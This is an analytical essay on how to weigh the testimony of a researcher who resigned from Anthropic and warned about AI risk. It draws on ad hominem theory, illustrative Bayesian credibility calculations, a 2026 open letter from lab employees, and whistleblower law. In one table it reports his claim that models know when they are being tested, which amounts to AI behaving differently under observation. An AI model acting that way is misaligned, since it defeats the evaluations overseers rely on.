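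OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same race, but until Coxon resigned, most of the public criticism from departing staff was about OpenAI. Competition alone cannot explain this difference. OpenAI's exit agreements make it harder to explain, because they should have reduced public criticism of the company. The cause may be how the two companies are run, which is still a structural explanation, or the choices and personalities of their leaders, which is an individual explanation applied to executives instead of critics.

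### What would count against the structural explanation

No event could disprove a theory in which safety researchers who leave are victims of the company's incentives and those who stay have been silenced by them. Such a theory therefore doesn't explain why any particular researcher left.

People have already read too much into the timing of departures. Fortune listed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the safety researchers whose exits in 2024 had weakened the company's work on AGI. Schulman went to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but wrote that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving, and that the company's leaders were committed to it. He may have been tactful, and OpenAI did lose an expert, but the date of his departure is not enough evidence to count it as a protest.

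To be worth believing, each part of the explanation has to rule something out:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Safety staff protest because they lack authority | Teams that can block a release produce as many protests as teams that cannot |
| Deadlines cause complaints | Internal complaints are as common in quiet months as in the weeks before a launch |
| Labs have come to accept warning signs as normal | Internal reviews show that limits stayed the same or became stricter after each incident |
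| Competition makes labs hurry | A lab keeps up its pace after its rivals have verifiably slowed down |

Outsiders can't yet check most of these claims, because the labs hold the records of internal complaints and reviews. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic, and those OpenAI has promised to admit, might be able to count complaints without revealing who made them.

Anthropic's training delay offers a rough test. If deadlines drive complaints, safety staff there should complain less in December 2026 than they did in August, and more again as the next launch approaches. A drop in complaints over one winter at one company would be weak evidence, since the staff may also be waiting to see whether the new commitments hold. But if complaints continued at the same rate while the pressure eased, the deadline part of the structural explanation would be somewhat less plausible.

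## How much a critic's motives should count

Jacob Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Anyone can examine his reasons for that judgement, and his motives make no difference to whether those reasons are good. He also wrote that executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press. Almost none of his readers had heard the conversations he was reporting, so his motives make some difference to whether readers should believe him about them.

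Samuel Johnson, borrowing from the chemist Robert Boyle, compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard when a child shoots it. A document, like an argument, has the same force whoever presents it, once someone has shown that it is genuine and that nothing important is missing.

### When an attack on the person is fair

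In his book *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton rejected the common view that personal attacks are always fallacies. People may attack a speaker by calling them a crank, alleging a bias such as a financial interest, or pointing out that they don't follow their own advice. They may also "poison the well" by claiming that the speaker is too committed to one side to be worth hearing.

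In an example Walton often used, a parent who smokes tells a child not to, and the child answers that the parent smokes too. The child has some reason to wonder how seriously the parent takes the advice, but the answer does not address the medical evidence. Dario Amodei is in the parent's position when he warns about AI and keeps building it.

Walton suggested three questions about any attack on a person's character or motives. Is the accusation true? Does the person's character or bias matter to this kind of discussion? Does the attacker conclude only that the claim deserves less weight, or that everyone should reject it whatever other evidence supports it? The accusation that Coxon has long feared AI is true and somewhat relevant to his testimony, but it doesn't justify dismissing what his colleagues confirmed.

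Philosophers disagree about why anyone should believe testimony. David Hume thought that people trust witnesses because experience has shown that witnesses are usually right. Thomas Reid thought that trust comes naturally and that doubt needs a reason. Motive matters on either view. Hume counted a witness's interest in what they affirm as a ground for suspicion, and on Reid's view a known grudge would be a reason for doubt. But motive is only one consideration. Walton also asked whether a witness's account is plausible and whether it is consistent with itself, the known facts and what other witnesses say.

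Coxon suggested a temporary ban and described executives' private fears in his resignation posts. The next day he talked about Anthropic's conduct and the testing of models in an interview that Axios' *Scoop* reported. These four claims differ in how much a listener has to rely on him:

| What Coxon said | Who could check it | Does his motive matter? |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary ban on making models more capable may be necessary | Anyone who can follow the arguments | No |
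| Models know when people are testing them | Researchers with access to the models | Very little |
| Executives express fear in private that they play down in the press | Only people who have heard them | Yes |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | Only people inside the company | Yes, but it makes him more believable, because the remark weakens his own case |

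His remark about Anthropic also limits what his resignation can prove. He had written that neither company was acting responsibly, but he told Axios that his concern about Anthropic was for the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". The two statements are consistent if he thinks racing is irresponsible in itself. But the remark to Axios is an argument about incentives, not a report of something he saw, and someone who had never worked at a lab could make it equally well.

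### A contented witness and an aggrieved one

A calculation shows how much a grievance should matter. All its numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones at a lab.

Suppose an employee says in public that her lab skipped an important safety test. Before she speaks, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the lab skipped it. A contented employee has a 4% chance of making this accusation if it is true and a 0.4% chance if it is false, perhaps because she misunderstood something. An aggrieved employee is much more likely to make it, with a 30% chance if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

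Now imagine 1,000 such labs, each with one employee of each kind. At 300 of them, the accusation would be true.

| | Contented employees | Aggrieved employees |
|---|---|---|
| True accusations, from 300 labs | 12 | 90 |
| False accusations, from 700 labs | 2.8 | 70 |
| Chance that an accusation is true | 12 ÷ 14.8, or about 0.81 | 90 ÷ 160, or about 0.56 |

The listener should trust the contented employee more. But the aggrieved employee's accusation still raises the probability that it is true from 0.30 to 0.56, because she is three times as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Her grievance would make the accusation worthless as evidence only if she were equally likely to make it whether it was true or false.

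Suppose documents then turn up that are ten times as likely to exist if the lab skipped the test, perhaps in half of the true cases and one in twenty of the false ones. Among the aggrieved employees' accusations, 45 true ones and 3.5 false ones would have such documents, so the chance that a documented accusation is true rises to about 0.93. This calculation holds only if the documents are independent of the employee. If she picked three emails out of thousands, somebody needs to see the rest.

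In this example, an audience that ignored everyone with a grievance would avoid 70 of the roughly 73 false accusations but miss 90 of the 102 true ones, because contented employees so rarely speak. If checking takes little effort, it makes more sense to investigate an aggrieved employee's accusation than to believe or dismiss it outright.

The example also assumes that grievances are equally common whether or not a lab skipped the test. That is often unrealistic, because being ignored about a skipped test can itself cause a grievance. Suppose instead that 40% of employees are aggrieved at labs that skipped the test and 20% at labs that didn't, with everything else unchanged. An aggrieved employee's accusation is then true with probability 0.72, and a contented employee's with probability 0.76. The grievance is now evidence that the lab skipped the test, which almost offsets the harm it does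 to the employee's credibility. Surveys have not found that whistleblowers are particularly disgruntled, but when one is, it matters a great deal when and why the grievance began.

### Companies and employees who stay

The same reasoning applies to a company's denial. Suppose a lab would deny the aggrieved employee's accusation 95% of the time if it were false and 90% of the time if it were true. The denial would lower the chance that she is right only from 0.56 to about 0.55. The lab could provide much stronger evidence by publishing dated results from the test, which outsiders could examine without trusting anyone's word.

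Both companies that Coxon criticised had large stakes in how the public saw them. According to Nolan, in September 2026 they were preparing to sell shares on the stock market, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI reportedly at more than $1 trillion. Neither a chief executive with that much at stake nor an employee with a grudge is necessarily lying about safety.

Employees who stay usually have shares and a salary to protect, and these interests affect some of their statements more than others. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon, in which he said that Anthropic "is trying its best" and then admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An employee has an obvious reason to say that the company is trying its best, whether or not it is. The admission could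 have embarrassed Anthropic shortly before it sold shares, so it deserves more weight. Courts similarly give special treatment to statements against a speaker's own interest.

The objection that talk of extinction is good for business because it makes the product sound powerful fits Hubinger's admission badly. He was saying that the company does not know how to control what it plans to build. The suspicion would be more reasonable for a vague remark about how amazing AI will be.

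Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks was similarly frank, writing that developers could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but had nothing that could reliably align them. He added that the plan, to the extent there was one, was to make AI systems good enough at alignment work to align their successors. Marks said he stayed at Anthropic because he hoped to make the worst outcomes less likely. A sceptic who dismisses this, without further evidence, as a well-paid man's excuse for keeping his job is treating Marks as others treated Coxon when they put his resignation down to ideology.

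### What Coxon gave up

Anthropic employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios.

Economists call this kind of sacrifice a costly signal. In 1973, Michael Spence showed that an act can reveal a quality in a person if the act is harder for people who are faking that quality. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years has less use for shares than someone who pretends to believe it, so giving them up is evidence of the belief. Coxon could also have waited two months, taken the shares and published the same posts.

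Coxon's forfeited shares are imperfect evidence of his sincerity. He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he had not given up every stake in the industry, although he criticised that company as well. Resigning can also bring rewards, such as fame or a job with a campaign group, that partly make up for the lost shares. An insincere person who badly wanted attention might accept that trade. But Coxon had almost no followers when he posted and could hardly have counted on the attention he got.

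Even perfect proof that a critic is sincere would not show that the critic is right. In 1892 the German hygienist Max von Pettenkofer drank a culture of cholera bacteria because he was convinced that the germ could not cause the disease by itself. He had only mild symptoms and kept his mistaken theory. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of bacteria that he believed caused stomach inflammation and ulcers. He fell ill, and his theory was correct. Both men were clearly sincere, but only evidence about the bacteria could show which of them was right.

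A critic's sincerity can rule out lying but not honest mistakes. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a critic is lying, that a lie would always be false, and that a sincere critic is right about a hard technical question half the time. The critic then has a 40% chance of being right, and proof of sincerity would raise that only to 50%.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon was "putting his money where his mouth is" by giving up his shares, but complained that he had offered no emails, screenshots or specific incidents. Forlini also quotes Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, who said that Coxon was not really blowing the whistle because he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. That is mostly fair. Confidentiality may have kept Coxon from publishing documents, but he said he had not seen Anthropic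 compromise safety to stay ahead, so there may have been nothing incriminating to publish.

### Colleagues who agree

How much Hubinger's and Marks's support for Coxon is worth depends on which of his claims they were supporting.

Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone. Hubinger is one of those people, so his answer that "we really do earnestly believe" this is first-hand evidence of what one of them believes. Marks, like Coxon, was describing other people's beliefs when he spoke about senior employees, but from a different position in the company. It doesn't matter for this claim that the three men share a worldview, because the claim is that people at the labs hold that worldview.

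The three men's shared background matters a great deal for the claim that AI could kill everyone. They worked for the same company, which attracts people who already worry about AI, and they had probably read many of the same books and internal reports. If one of those sources contains a mistake, all three may have repeated it.

A second accusation is stronger evidence when it is independent of the first. The aggrieved employee's accusation raised the chance that the lab had skipped the test from 0.30 to 0.56. If a second employee just like her made the same accusation without having heard hers, the chance would rise to about 0.79, but it would stay at 0.56 if he believed whatever she said and repeated it. Most colleagues fall somewhere between these two cases.

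Some support for Coxon came from people with weaker links to him. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the race towards self-improving AI risky in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. Pachocki works for a rival, and because he wrote first, the reaction to Coxon's posts cannot have influenced him. But he was writing about the pace of development and the need for rules, and he also hopes more powerful AI will help make later systems safe.

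In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%. The typical answer was 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Most of these researchers did not work on safety at Anthropic, so their answers make it harder to dismiss the fear as peculiar to one company. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is more alarming because it covers only a decade, while the survey questions had no deadline. The survey also measures only how worried researchers are, which may not match how dangerous AI is.

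### The July letter

Hubinger, Marks and Coxon had already all signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of leading AI companies. Their agreement in September was therefore less surprising than it looked to people who had never heard of any of them.

Reports disagree about how many people signed because the number kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on the first day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives 1,224 a day later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the letter's site listed 1,324 by 2 August. Reports of about 1,100 and of more than 1,300 are both correct for their dates, but the later figure better represents the letter as a whole.

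*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list from the first day, with 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) were anonymous. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

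The letter said there was "a real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needed them. It did not mention extinction or accuse any company of recklessness. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The letter therefore supports Coxon's claim that many insiders are worried, but not his claim that their employers are acting irresponsibly.

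The signatories also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of the comments they left. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately slowing AI might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman wanted the labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government got involved. Agreement among people who otherwise differ is better evidence than agreement within a like-minded group, whose members are more likely to share the same mistakes. But the signatories agreed on something modest, which is partly why so many could sign.

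Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the companies approved, most employees risked little by signing, though that doesn't make their signatures insincere. A cynic could add that slowing everyone down would suit the companies already ahead. The anonymous signatories may have seen more risk, or may just have valued their privacy.

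### Why whistleblower law mostly ignores motive

Lawmakers have had to decide whether someone who reports wrongdoing out of spite or greed deserves protection from retaliation. The working paper *Emerging criminal and human rights issues related to whistleblowing* describes a recurring debate about whether such people should count as whistleblowers. The law now mostly protects them in Europe, Britain and the American federal government.

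The EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), begins with recitals that explain its binding articles. Recital 32 states that a person's motives "should be irrelevant in deciding whether they should receive protection". Protection depends instead on whether the person had reasonable grounds to believe, given what they knew at the time, that the report was true. According to the recital, this requirement is enough to exclude people who knowingly report falsehoods, while still protecting those who make an honest mistake.

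Other recitals also set limits that don't depend on motive. Recital 43 supports protecting people who have reasonable suspicions but no proof, though not people who pass on rumours or fully public information. Recital 22 allows countries to send purely personal disputes between colleagues to a different procedure. Someone who reports a breach of the law is therefore not disqualified for having quarrelled with a manager, though the quarrel itself doesn't count as a breach.

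Britain used to apply a stricter test. Its 1998 whistleblower law required most reports to be "in good faith", and in 2004 the Court of Appeal held that this meant more than honesty. The claimant, Mrs Street, had accused the manager of a centre for unemployed workers in Derbyshire of fraud. An employment tribunal accepted that she believed her allegations but denied her protection because it found that she had acted out of personal antagonism towards him. The Court of Appeal upheld that decision.

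Later that year Dame Janet Smith recommended dropping the good-faith requirement. She was the judge who led the public inquiry into Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered more than 200 of his patients. She argued that a report can serve the public interest even when the person making it has mixed or malicious motives. For example, a colleague who had reported Shipman out of pure dislike could still have saved lives.

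In 2013, Parliament replaced the good-faith test with a requirement that British workers reasonably believe their report is in the public interest. The government added this requirement mainly to stop people from using the law for disputes about their own contracts. Keeping the good-faith test as well would have made whistleblowers meet two requirements. Workers who report in bad faith no longer lose protection, but a tribunal can reduce their compensation by up to 25%.

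In the United States, the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 made a similar change for federal employees, whose disclosures no longer lose protection because of their motives. Congress wanted to undo exceptions that judges had read into earlier law. A Senate committee had warned in 1988 that protecting only disclosures made for certain purposes would restrict the flow of information from employees who knew about wrongdoing. The test is now whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably conclude that they showed wrongdoing. American law even uses self-interest to bring out information, by paying people who expose fraud against the government.

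All these rules concern who deserves protection. A tribunal may still doubt a witness with a grudge, as any other listener may, but the rules change what an employer gains by proving the grudge. In Britain before 2013, evidence of spite could defeat an honest whistleblower's whole claim, whereas now it can reduce the compensation by a quarter at most.
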